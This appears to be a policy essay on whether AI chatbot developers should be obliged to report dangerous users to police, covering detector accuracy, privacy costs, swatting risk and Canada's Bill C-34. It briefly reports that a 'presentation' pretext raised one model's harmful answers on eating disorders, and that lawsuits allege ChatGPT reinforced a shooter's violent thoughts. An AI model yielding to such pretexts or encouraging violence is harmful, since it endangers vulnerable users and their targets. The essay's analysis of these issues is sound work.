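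The example also assumes that reviewers are very good at spotting the detector's mistakes. But they read the same text as the detector, so a realistic thriller that it wrongly flags may well fool them too. If they wrongly passed on 1 per cent of the harmless users instead of 0.1 per cent, the share of correct referrals would fall from 45 per cent to 7.5 per cent, even with no penalty for failing to report.

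Repeated warning signs could make referrals more accurate. If the flags were independent, requiring two would leave 81 attackers and only ten harmless people, before any human review. In practice they would be far from independent, since a novelist who sets off the detector once will probably do so again. A second sign is more useful if it is of a different kind, such as a user asking about a colleague's movements after weeks of raging about her.

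OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes short notes about such signs of danger, which ChatGPT can take into account in later conversations. In tests across several conversations, OpenAI's measure of safe responses improved by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. The tests measured how ChatGPT replied, so they do not show whether the notes would help reviewers choose whom to report.

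### How accurate real detectors are

The best evidence from real conversations concerns self-harm. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones a language model had flagged, and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. The model had flagged all six and five others. Its specificity was therefore 99.2 per cent, but 45 per cent of its flags were wrong. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and six cases are too few to establish how often the model would miss such conversations.

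The model did this well partly because 1 per cent of the conversations involved self-harm. With the same specificity, a detector used to find 100 attackers among a billion users would flag 8.4 million harmless people, or 84,000 for every attacker. The 99.99 per cent in the example is therefore a generous assumption.

The researchers also tried two thresholds, running the model four times on each conversation. In a sample of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, they sent clinicians any conversation flagged at least once, unless Ash's own safety software had already caught it. The clinicians confirmed 45 of the 276 they received. For another 10,000 conversations in December, the researchers required at least three flags, and the clinicians confirmed 35 of 68. The comparison is rough because the samples come from different months, but the looser rule found only ten more real cases and produced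 198 more false alarms. A penalty for failing to report would push companies towards looser rules.

Tests on violence towards others are less realistic. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested a filter made by Verily, a health technology company that employs most of them. They used 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described crises such as suicide, abuse or violence. The filter caught 99 per cent of the crises. For violence towards others, it missed one message and wrongly flagged eight.

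However, the harmless half of the messages were about matters like appointments, insurance and diet, which are easy to distinguish from a murder plan. The test did not show whether the filter could distinguish a murder plan from a murder mystery. On a second set of messages, which people had written, the filter's specificity fell from 99.2 to 85.9 per cent. Nelson and colleagues calculated that if one message in 200 were a real crisis, about 38 per cent of flags would be right at the higher specificity and 3 per cent at the lower one.

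*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) comes closer to the task a developer faces, because it used a language model to find users' violent thoughts in chat logs. Human annotators agreed with eight of the model's ten flags and found no violent thoughts in ten messages it had not flagged. But the test was very small, and many people who have violent thoughts never plan to act on them.

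Real systems may also miss far more than one dangerous user in ten. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a nonprofit, tested ChatGPT with simulated children in crisis and found that the promised alerts to parents failed in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The review or the alert could have failed rather than the detection, and simulated children may not behave like real ones. If the sensitivity of the detector in the example were only 50 per cent, reviewers would refer 45 attackers instead of 81.

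### Why harmless conversations look like threats

Reviewers take a threat more seriously if it includes a target, a weapon and a date, but crime novelists and researchers testing the chatbot's safeguards also include all three. In role-play, the user also writes in the first person, as if the events were happening now. People who are venting may name a real person and feel real anger without intending to hurt anyone.

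If a detector ignored users who say they are writing fiction, dangerous users would say so too. Similar excuses can work on chatbots. When Stamatis and colleagues added "This is for a presentation" to requests about eating disorders, the share of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 rose from 35 to 80 per cent.

Real plans can also look harmless. On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger set off a truck full of explosive material outside a Las Vegas hotel. According to The Star, he had asked ChatGPT five days earlier how much of a dynamite-like material he could legally buy, what calibre of gun would set it off and which phones he could activate without giving personal information. None of these questions contains a threat. A detector sensitive enough to flag them would also flag questions from many hobbyists and worried parents.

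An admission of past abuse is easier to judge than a plan in one respect, because nobody has to predict what the user will do. If the user mentions a child he lives with, the authorities can try to find and question that child. But the police may have less to check, since abuse from 20 years ago may have left no trace, while a man planning a shooting may have bought a gun. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder are tormented by the fear that they have harmed a child, and may confess to things they never did. Survivors also describe abuse in detail, and software could mistake their accounts for admissions.

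A reviewer can therefore be most confident in a detailed account of ongoing abuse of an identifiable child. A report could also do the most good in this case.

### How well professionals predict violence

Trained people who meet a person face to face predict violence only moderately well. *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) followed patients from an American psychiatric emergency department for six months. Of the patients whom clinicians had expected to be violent, 53 per cent were, compared with 36 per cent of a matched group who had not worried the clinicians.

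Structured questionnaires have similar limits. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined results for 24,827 people in 73 samples. Of the people rated moderate or high risk by tools for predicting violence, 41 per cent went on to commit a violent offence.

The hit rates of 41 and 53 per cent, which may sound adequate for a police referral, depend on the base rate in the groups studied, who were mostly psychiatric patients and offenders. Among the flagged users in the example, only one in 1,100 is an attacker, so a reviewer who was no better than the clinicians at telling who is dangerous would barely improve on the software.

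Reviewers also know much less than clinicians do. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the Canadian law professor Diab opposes a strict reporting duty for this reason. A threat assessor looks at a person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, while an AI company usually has only "fragments of language". Diab uses the example of the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whom the police already knew well. They had made several mental health calls to her home and had seized guns from the household, though the lawful owner later successfully petitioned for their return. Hospitals had held her involuntarily more than once.

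These facts are also a reason to report. The police knew about the guns and the mental health crises, and OpenAI knew about the conversations on gun violence, but nobody knew about both. A referral that looks weak to a reviewer may look stronger to an officer who can see the user's address in a firearms file. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI, argues that the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible. That would give the decision to people with more information, but it would also send them many more cases.

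### What police find when they check automated reports

Automated reporting has been used longest for child abuse images. These should be easier to judge than conversations because an officer can open the file. Irish police received 4,192 referrals in 2020 from NCMEC, the US clearinghouse. They marked 852 (20 per cent) as child abuse material and 471 (11 per cent) as not, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' statement *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022). The police gave children playing on a beach as an example of an innocent picture.

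Most of the other referrals were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The police could not determine the person's age in 506 cases, judged 606 to be below an unexplained threshold, and could not follow up the internet addresses in 940. They called only 409 referrals "actionable". A report can therefore be accurate but useless, so a law that counted only false accusations would miss much of the wasted work.

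German figures are newer and much larger. The federal criminal police (BKA) received 205,728 referrals from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 (52 per cent) were relevant under German criminal law, according to a joint statement with the interior ministry and the federal abuse commissioner (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The rest were not necessarily all mistakes, because some may have involved material that is illegal only in the United States. The BKA's president said the agency had passed cases to state authorities about 16,000 times, and heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that BKA staff are already overwhelmed.

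The share of relevant referrals was about the same in 2023, at 89,336 (Bundestag, 2025) out of 180,287. But the total has nearly quadrupled from 55,635 in 2020, according to the BKA. Even with stable accuracy, the German police now have to sort through several times as many irrelevant reports as in 2020.

One mistaken report can do a lot of damage. In 2022 the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone uploaded the photos to Google, which flagged them, closed his account and reported him. The police obtained a warrant for his data and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator had trouble telling him so, because closing the account had cut off his email and phone number. Google still refused to restore the account.

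Google's software correctly identified a child's genitals in the pictures, but the pictures did not show that they were taken for a doctor's appointment. A conversation can mislead a reviewer in the same way if the user never typed the innocent explanation, for example that he is preparing for a part in a play.

### Why a penalty for silence produces more reports

A company that simply wanted to minimise its own losses would compare two risks. Let p be the probability that a user is dangerous, L the company's loss if it stays silent about a dangerous user, and C its cost if it reports a harmless one. Reporting is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when:

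p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose that a mistaken report costs the company $1,000 in staff time and lost customers, and that failing to report a dangerous user costs it an average of $100,000 in lawsuits and bad publicity. The company would save money by reporting anyone whose chance of being dangerous is above about 1 per cent. If a new penalty raises the cost of failing to report to $1 million, and immunity for good-faith reports cuts the cost of a mistake to $100, the threshold falls to about 0.01 per cent. About 0.09 per cent of the flags in the example are correct, which is above that threshold, so the company would save money by forwarding all 100,000 flagged conversations to the police unread.

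A real company would worry about its reputation if it did this, and a legislature could require human review. There appears to be no study of how a penalty changes the decisions of reviewers at AI companies. The nearest evidence is the defensive filing by banks and the lower confirmation rate among the extra reports in Western Australia, and both suggest that a penalty leads to reports of weaker cases. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian expert in cybersecurity law, said that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" because the police lack the capacity, according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). But she thinks the police should hear about serious threats that are not yet imminent.

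Without any penalty, a company may report too little. OpenAI told the New York Times that it was concerned about referring cases that turn out to be nothing, because an interrogation can be so distressing. Marple suspects that companies also want to avoid the embarrassment of revealing what their chatbots said. In the formula, that embarrassment reduces what a company gains by reporting people who really are dangerous. A modest penalty could offset it, but it is difficult to set one that does so without giving the company a reason to report everybody.

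### When a low hit rate is acceptable

Supporters of a duty to report can reply that a low hit rate is acceptable if each check imposes little burden and the harm is grave. At a hit rate of 4 per cent, the police would check about 23 harmless people for every attacker. If each check took a short phone call, and some of the attacks would have killed ten people, hardly anyone would object to the checks.

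Reports of child abuse images support this reply. Irish police marked only one in five referrals as abuse material in 2020, yet NCMEC is responsible for the vast majority of Ireland's successful prosecutions for online child sexual abuse, according to The Irish Times' *The US centre behind most of Ireland’s online child sex abuse prosecutions*.

But for planned violence, a simple check may not reveal much. An officer who opens an image can often see at once whether it is illegal. If an officer phones a man about his threats, the man will probably say he was joking, whether or not he was. To learn more, the police have to search gun records, speak to the person he threatened or visit his home. A records search does the user little harm, but sending armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis can cause a death.

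Some checks will fail to stop an attack. If the police can prevent one in ten of the attacks they hear about, the penalty in the example produces about 4,200 additional mistaken reports for each additional attack prevented. That could be reasonable if the police clear nearly everyone with a records search, but it would be very hard to defend if it meant 4,200 home visits.

Police capacity matters too, because mistaken reports can delay the investigation of correct ones. With the penalty, the police in the example receive more than 11 times as many referrals. If they take them in order of arrival, they might need weeks to reach an attacker whom they would otherwise have investigated on the first day. Companies could reduce the delay by ranking their referrals and explaining what makes each one alarming.

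How much a check harms people also depends on what happens to them afterwards. Irish police kept the email addresses, screen names and internet addresses of people they had cleared, although a data protection adviser in the force had said there might be no legal basis for it. RTÉ reported that the force defended the practice. If a mistaken referral leaves a permanent entry in a police file, even a check that the user never notices can harm them.

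Cheon and colleagues would avoid most of these problems by requiring stronger evidence before a referral. They would always require human review, and normally a serious and imminent danger to an identifiable target. If the target or timing is unclear, they would still allow a referral when the user has made concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, and a reviewer has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out. Few novelists or angry employees would meet that test. Livelsberger might not have met it either, because the questions he asked five days before the explosion showed his preparations but no intent to attack.

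## What reporting costs in privacy and candour

Most of the people a reporting duty would harm are not dangerous. Developers scan everyone's chats to find a few alarming ones, the police visit some people who meant no harm, and others may stop confiding in chatbots. A hoaxer could also type a threat in someone else's name to get police sent to that person's home. Meanwhile, the most careful dangerous users can switch to a service that no company can read.

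### Scanning everyone's conversations

Scanning chats for danger reduces privacy even for users who are never flagged and don't notice the scanning. A chatbot has to process every word in order to reply, but scanning also produces a judgement about the user. A system that tracks warning signs over several weeks has to keep some record of people's moods and grudges, including those of people who are just having a bad month. Hackers could steal that record, or a future government could demand it for some other purpose.

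Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, argues in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that requiring companies like OpenAI to share users' information with the police would heighten existing concerns, because these companies already hold very sensitive information and have wide discretion over what to do with it.

Scanning chats is also more intrusive than most email scanning. Email companies mainly look for copies of known child abuse images, but software looking for a planned murder in a chat has to interpret what the user meant.

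Scanning can also expose people who have never used the chatbot. The public defender Stephen Hardwick, quoted by Al-Sibai in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, worried about defence lawyers, who often write about crimes. Suppose a lawyer pastes a client's account of an assault into a chatbot to help prepare the case. The software detects a detailed admission, and a reviewer may read it, although the client told only his lawyer.

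Some remedies for missed cases further reduce users' privacy. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI assured Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it would recheck past cases against its new criteria, according to Diab. A company can only recheck conversations it has kept, so it has to store the alarming chats of people it decided not to report.

Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, expects any power to demand personal information to grow. She told Osman (2026), in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*, that governments will always find another reason why access would serve the public good. OpenAI's rules have expanded quickly since August 2025, to cover vaguer threats and alerts to some parents. Each step had a reasonable justification, and several followed deaths, but Cavoukian would expect the rules to expand through justifications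 like these.

A reporting duty would account for only part of this loss of privacy and candour, because the largest developers already scan chats without one. "It's already happening, in the absence of regulation, anyway," Taylor Owen of McGill University told Osman. A duty would add whatever extra scanning, reading and storage it caused. That might be very little if the duty began only once an employee had read a credible threat, but a great deal if companies faced large fines for missing one.

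Canada's government tried to limit extra scanning when it wrote Bill C-34, the online safety bill it introduced in June 2026. The first-reading text does not require services to search their content proactively for harmful material, though regulations may require technology that blocks uploads of child sexual abuse material. The bill also exempts private messaging on social media from its duties, but only for messages to other users, so the exemption does not protect what someone confides to a chatbot.

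### Police at the wrong door

A mistaken referral can bring officers to the home of someone who is angry, ill or confused, and the visit can be dangerous. About a fifth of the people killed in the Washington Post's database of fatal US police shootings, begun in 2015, had a known mental illness. Many of the readers whose reactions Al-Sibai collected raised this danger when OpenAI first announced its referrals. Al-Sibai also mentions a man whom police killed in 2025 during a mental health crisis involving a chatbot. His father had called the police, so the case is evidence about how officers handle such crises, not about company referrals.

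The great majority of police visits to people in crisis end without a shooting, and some get a person into treatment. No published figures appear to exist on what happens to people AI developers report by mistake, so any estimate of the harm has to rely on data from other kinds of police contact.

Sending someone other than the police would probably help in only a few cases. Denver sends a mental health worker and a paramedic to some emergency calls, and Dee and Pyne found in 2022 that reports of minor crimes fell by 34 per cent in the areas the programme served. But Denver's teams do not take calls that involve weapons or violence. Nearly every user a developer refers has threatened someone, so police would probably have to attend, perhaps with a clinician.

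A report exposes the user's private life even if the visit that follows is gentle. Investigators judge a threat better when they have the surrounding conversation, but that conversation may also reveal an affair, an abortion or a drug habit. Sending more context therefore makes mistakes less likely but more humiliating for the user. OpenAI told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. Teenagers are a particular concern because their parents may also read the conversation.

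A person can be held in custody over a report before anyone knows whether it was right. The Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported spent 54 days in custody, and his lawyer says he is innocent. If a court agrees, the referral will have led to an innocent man's detention, but if he did intend to kill his son, detaining him may have saved the boy's life. Anyone counting the harm from referrals has to treat such cases as unresolved until the courts decide them.

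### What people stop saying

People tell chatbots things they might tell nobody else. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that the most revealing conversations in chat histories donated by users often contained personal and emotionally intense stories. It suggests that users may feel comfortable because they believe they are anonymous and not being judged. A reporting duty undermines both beliefs. *AI regulation and Canadians' privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Nagai, 2026) reports that Jim Richberg of the security company Fortinet told a conference in March 2026 that more than one in seven North American teenagers take mental health advice from a chatbot every week.

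Two well-known studies that predate chatbots examined whether surveillance deters people from looking up sensitive subjects. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US government was collecting internet data on a huge scale, and researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms also fell, including searches for personal terms unrelated to terrorism. Almost all of these people were acting lawfully, and most had no reason to think that anyone would contact them.

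Chatbot users might react more strongly, since they reveal more and the police do visit some of them. They might also react less strongly, because news of a few hundred referrals is far less shocking than the Snowden revelations. There is little direct evidence either way. Diab argues that if users think anything they say could trigger a police report, the conversations will change or stop. Neilson, in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, says that if the bill passes, Canadians should rationally assume someone is monitoring their chats. Both are predictions, and Neilson works for a group campaigning against the bill.

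In October 2026, British Columbia's privacy commissioner (Harvey (2026), in *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit*) cited a survey in which 78 per cent of Canadians had refused to give an organisation their information and 52 per cent had deleted an account over privacy concerns. But these answers were about organisations in general. ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, when OpenAI disclosed its police referrals, to about 800 million that October. This growth shows that users did not leave en masse, but not whether some stopped discussing particular subjects, because a user who no longer mentions her violent thoughts may still use ChatGPT for other things.

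On a service with a billion users, 1.5 million people a week might show signs of suicidal planning. If fear of the police stopped 1 per cent of them from confiding in the chatbot, 15,000 people a week would lose whatever help it gives. Most would have nothing to fear, since OpenAI appears not to refer self-harm cases to the police. But someone in despair who has seen a headline about ChatGPT and the police may not know that.

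It is uncertain how much users would lose if reporting made them confide less in chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* found that using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, and that the association was stronger among people who disclosed more. Unhappy people may be more likely to confide in chatbots, so this doesn't establish that confiding does harm, but it is a reason not to assume that every lost conversation would have been useful. A teenager who stops confiding in a chatbot may be better off if she tells an aunt instead, but she is probably worse off if she tells nobody.

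A precise reporting rule should silence fewer users than a vague one. If a developer tells users that it reports credible threats against other people but not suicidal thoughts, the people most in need of help have less reason to hold back.

### Threats typed in someone else's name

Swatting means making a false emergency report to send armed police to someone's home. In December 2017 a hoaxer in California told police in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage. He gave the address of Andrew Finch, a stranger, and an officer shot Finch dead on his doorstep. A court sentenced the hoaxer to 20 years in prison.

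Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would stop people from doing the same thing through ChatGPT. A hoaxer could open an account in the victim's name, mention the victim's street and workplace, and describe buying a gun for an attack on Friday. A former partner who still knew the victim's password could do it from the victim's real account, where the threat would appear among months of genuine conversations.

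Human review is a weak defence against hoaxes. Reviewers are good at dismissing threats that sound like fiction or lack detail, but a hoaxer will deliberately add detail. Publishing the exact test for a referral would show him what to include. Police may also trust a report from a large company more than an anonymous phone call.

In other respects, a chatbot is a poor tool for a hoaxer. A phone call can bring officers within minutes, whereas a developer may take days to refer a case, and its reviewers may dismiss it. The developer also has evidence that a telephone operator lacks, such as records of the devices and internet addresses used to access the account. If a user has always logged in from Leeds and the threats come from a new device in Toronto, a reviewer has good reason to suspect a hoax. When developers refer a case, they should include the login history and state whether they have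 verified the user's identity. No chatbot hoax of this kind appears to have become public, but the risk will grow if more companies report more users and the police come to treat their reports as routine.

### Where dangerous users can go

Anyone with a reasonably powerful computer can download a language model and run it at home, where no company sees the conversation. Others can use a service such as Meta's Incognito Chat. A man planning a murder can easily switch to either, so a duty to report could drive away some of the people it is meant to identify and leave everyone else under scrutiny.

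In the earlier example of planned attacks, the company referred 81 attackers and 100 harmless people, so 45 per cent of its referrals were correct. If half the attackers moved to private models, it would refer about 40 attackers and the same 100 harmless people, and the share of correct referrals would fall to 29 per cent. The company would still scan just as many innocent conversations.

Moving to a downloaded model may also make an attacker more dangerous. A mainstream chatbot often refuses to help with violence and can suggest a crisis line. A downloaded model may do neither, because users can remove its safeguards. Mainstream chatbots may not always restrain attackers, though. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced the attacker's violent thoughts.

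Many dangerous people don't switch services. Jesse Van Rootselaar went back to ChatGPT even after OpenAI banned her, and Matthew Livelsberger used it to ask about explosives. OpenAI made its 200-odd referrals in the summer of 2026, about a year after it publicly said it might call the police. People also keep uploading child abuse images to large services that are known to scan for them. Some of these people are impulsive or ill, and others probably never think about who might read their words.

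These cases are a biased sample, because an attacker who uses a private model leaves nothing for a developer to find. They still show that a reporting duty would reach some real attackers. It would tend to miss the patient and careful ones, who may be the hardest to stop by other means.

Someone planning an attack may want a chatbot's help, which gives them a reason to switch to one that won't report them. A man who has abused a child has no practical need to mention it, and if he fears a report he can keep it to himself. For a duty modelled on the confession laws, users staying silent is therefore probably a bigger problem than users switching chatbots.

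When attackers move to services whose operators cannot read what users write, scanning everyone catches fewer attackers but intrudes on innocent users just as much. The case for acting on a threat that a reviewer has already read is weakened much less, because the person who made it did not leave. Legislators could try to ban services that operators cannot read, but that would take privacy away from everyone who uses them. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a law that would have required a messaging company to weaken encryption for all its users.

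### What data protection law allows

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal ground to give someone's personal data to the police. One ground covers disclosures necessary to protect a person's "vital interests", chiefly their life. That person need not be the user, so a developer could use this ground to report a man who said he would kill his former wife that night. But according to the regulation's preamble, companies should normally use it to protect a third person only if no other ground clearly applies.

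Developers often have a legal ground for disclosing personal data other than protecting someone's life. The GDPR's preamble treats reporting possible crimes to the authorities, in individual cases, as a legitimate interest of the company. A legal obligation is also a ground in itself, so a European developer with a duty to report under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act would not need to show that a life was at risk to justify the disclosure.

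Stricter rules protect health information, which is common in alarming chats. The vital-interests exception covers this information only when the person it concerns is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A user who describes his psychosis while threatening a neighbour may be capable of consenting but unwilling to. To refer him, the developer would need a different exception, such as one based on a law that serves a substantial public interest. The scanning that led to the referral affects every user and needs a separate legal ground.

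The Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (PIPEDA, 2000) lets a company disclose information without consent to a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. It also lets a company take information to a government institution on its own initiative if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a past, present or imminent breach of the law. This second permission does not require an emergency, so it could cover an admission of abuse from ten years ago.

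Neither permission obliges a company to report, and it is unclear whether either would have covered Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. If she only described violent scenarios, there may have been no emergency and no crime about to happen. A legislature that wanted reports on weaker evidence would have to require them, and PIPEDA allows any disclosure that the law requires.

After an emergency disclosure, PIPEDA requires the company to inform the person in writing without delay. Without this notice, someone who was wrongly reported may never learn why the police have a file on them. But the notice could also lead someone who is planning an attack to hide their gun. The permission to disclose information about breaches of the law has no notice requirement, so a company can sometimes avoid informing the person by relying on that permission instead. Bill C-34 forbids a social media service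 from mentioning a report to the police when it tells users what it did about a flagged post. A law for chatbots could require notice once the police have closed the case.

### What regulators have said since Tumbler Ridge

Canada's federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has not opposed a reporting duty. Three weeks after the shooting, he said in *Building trust* (2026) that the law should protect Canadians from imminent harm, but with "appropriate thresholds and safeguards" for their privacy. He did not say what the threshold should be, and nearly everyone disagrees about that.

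In his May 2026 *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, Dufresne announced that OpenAI had broken Canadian privacy law in the way it first trained ChatGPT. He and three provincial regulators had found that the company collected too much personal information and made it hard for people to correct or delete what it held. OpenAI agreed to changes that satisfied him under the federal law. The regulators' formal investigations have not dealt with police referrals, but a reporting duty would require OpenAI to handle very sensitive information.

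British Columbia's commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and about ChatGPT's interactions with the shooter. The company did not provide it, so the office opened an investigation in June and ordered disclosure in September, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The office is investigating how ChatGPT uses personal information in its replies, including whether those replies might influence behaviour. In Nagai's coverage of the March conference, Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, similarly asked whether the chatbot had manipulated the shooter or planted an idea.

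The federal privacy commissioner cannot issue orders to companies or fine them. According to Dufresne's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), a second bill, C-36, would give those powers to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would take over private-sector privacy enforcement. Under Bill C-34, a digital safety commission would advise services on when to notify the police and would have to take privacy into account. If Parliament passes both bills and the two commissions are the same body, one regulator would influence how readily companies report users and also penalise those that mishandle users' data. It could weigh safety and privacy together, but after another shooting it would face great pressure to favour more reports.

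### Victims' interests and the case for a public rule

People endangered by a chatbot's user have an interest in privacy as well as safety. A woman whose former partner records her movements in a chatbot has lost some of her privacy, and she cannot object because she doesn't know. An abused child whose stepfather describes the abuse to a chatbot has lost much more. A rule that keeps the conversation completely confidential puts the user's privacy ahead of theirs.

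Failing to stop an attack can also do far more harm than a mistaken visit. Maya Gebala was 12 when she was shot in the head and neck at Tumbler Ridge. Her family, who are suing OpenAI, told Nagai that she had been trying to lock the library door to protect other students. No one knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, but people harmed when threats go unreported should count as much as people harmed by surveillance.

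Since the scanning already happens, users might be better off with a public rule than with each company's private one. Legislators could limit what software may look for, how long a company may keep a flag, and who may read the conversation. Users could challenge the rule in court, which they can hardly do with an internal policy they have never seen. Canadians also seem to trust the state more than companies. Osman cites a survey for the federal commissioner in which 62 per cent thought the government respected their privacy rights, against 40 per cent for businesses.

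Geist thought OpenAI's high threshold for telling the police sounded reasonable, but he wants companies to be much more open about their standards. He told BetaKit that legislation might be needed if they refuse or if their standards fall short. Diab prefers voluntary standards that companies work out with the government, police and mental health experts, because he thinks a strict duty would lead to too many reports. He also points out that an independent agency to assess companies' reports would still depend on constant scanning.

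A public rule requiring companies to report dangerous users would protect users only if it also restricted the companies. A law that only punished failure to report would leave the present scanning in place and give companies a reason to do more of it. If the law also limited data retention, required human review and gave wrongly reported people a way to clear their names, ordinary users could have more privacy than they do now.

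## The forms a reporting duty could take

A legislature that wants developers to report dangerous users could choose among at least five designs. It could agree voluntary standards with the companies, or make them disclose how they decide whom to refer. It could require a referral once an employee has read a credible threat. It could make developers report suspicious users much as banks report suspicious payments, or it could prosecute people who stay silent, as Queensland does. Canada's government chose disclosure in the online safety bill it introduced four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The victims' families are asking American courts to recognise a stronger duty.

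### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

Sections 48 to 57 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) set out the safety duties of chatbot companies, and none of them mentions the police. Under section 51, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. If a man typed that he would kill his former wife on Friday, the chatbot would have to direct him to a crisis service, but section 51 would not require the company to warn her or call the police.

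That could change without a new Act. Section 52 requires companies to take any further measures that regulations set out for the same emergencies, and those measures could arguably include a referral to the police.

The bill would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on notifying the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This covers much more than the imminent and credible risks that OpenAI reports to police, although the Commission could recommend reporting only part of it. A company that ignored the guidelines would probably not break the law, but a court might well consult them when deciding whether the company had been careless.

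Chatbot companies would have to disclose as much about their referrals as social media companies would. Under section 58, each company must give the Commission a digital safety plan that includes any criteria it uses to decide whether to notify the police. The plan must also give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each. The company then publishes the plan, but without the circumstances or anything else about its referrals that could prejudice an investigation. It may also leave out trade secrets and confidential business information, so it could try to keep its criteria secret on that ground.

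These plans would provide some details missing from OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals in a quarter, such as which police forces received them. Section 58 does not require a company to report how many users it banned for violence without referring them, but regulations could add that number to the list.

The bill lets employees complain to the Commission and ask it to keep their names confidential. It creates no duty to refer, so a reviewer whose managers refused to call the police could not accuse them of breaking one. But the reviewer could probably complain that the company was not following the criteria in its own plan.

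British Columbia had asked for more than the bill provides. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but complained that it does not require AI companies to report violent content to the police, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Marc Miller, the federal minister in charge of the bill, told her that the government wanted to set out that responsibility in guidelines.

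The province still has time to press for an amendment. On 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to turn to amendments in the new year (howardalaw, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). The government has a majority, so Miller can largely decide which changes succeed. The committee has argued mainly about a minimum age for social media and the definition of hate speech.

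A compulsory referral would also have to satisfy the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's Charter statement, explains that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. A duty that began only after an employee had read a threat would be easier to defend on that test than a duty to scan every chat. The Charter's protection of free expression covers almost any attempt to convey meaning, but not threats of violence. It would still protect a thriller that contained the same words as a real threat.

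### Laws in other countries

California and New York also require chatbot companies to respond to users in crisis without involving the police. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they make these referrals. New York's law on AI companions requires a similar response to suicidal thoughts.

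Elsewhere, laws that compel reports to the authorities mostly concern particular kinds of material. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 provides for companies to report child sexual exploitation content to the National Crime Agency. Australia's online safety rules require social media services to report child abuse and pro-terror material that points to a serious and immediate threat to someone's safety. Neither duty would cover a man's private plan to murder his former wife. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act would, but only if private chats count as hosted content.

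### How courts may create a duty first

By September 2026, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 37 claims over Tumbler Ridge, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm behind the first seven, lists negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting and product liability among its claims. If the courts held OpenAI liable for negligence in not telling the police, they would in effect create a reporting duty.

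The plaintiffs first have to persuade a court to extend the exception that *Tarasoff* made for therapists. Lior thinks courts could extend it to AI companies, depending on what a company knew and how reliable the information was. The argument is in one respect easier than in *Tarasoff*, because a therapist who warns a victim breaks a professional duty of confidence, and the company behind a general-purpose chatbot owes its users much less confidentiality. Lior adds that a negligence claim lets a court avoid deciding whether a chatbot is legally a "product", a question scholars dispute.

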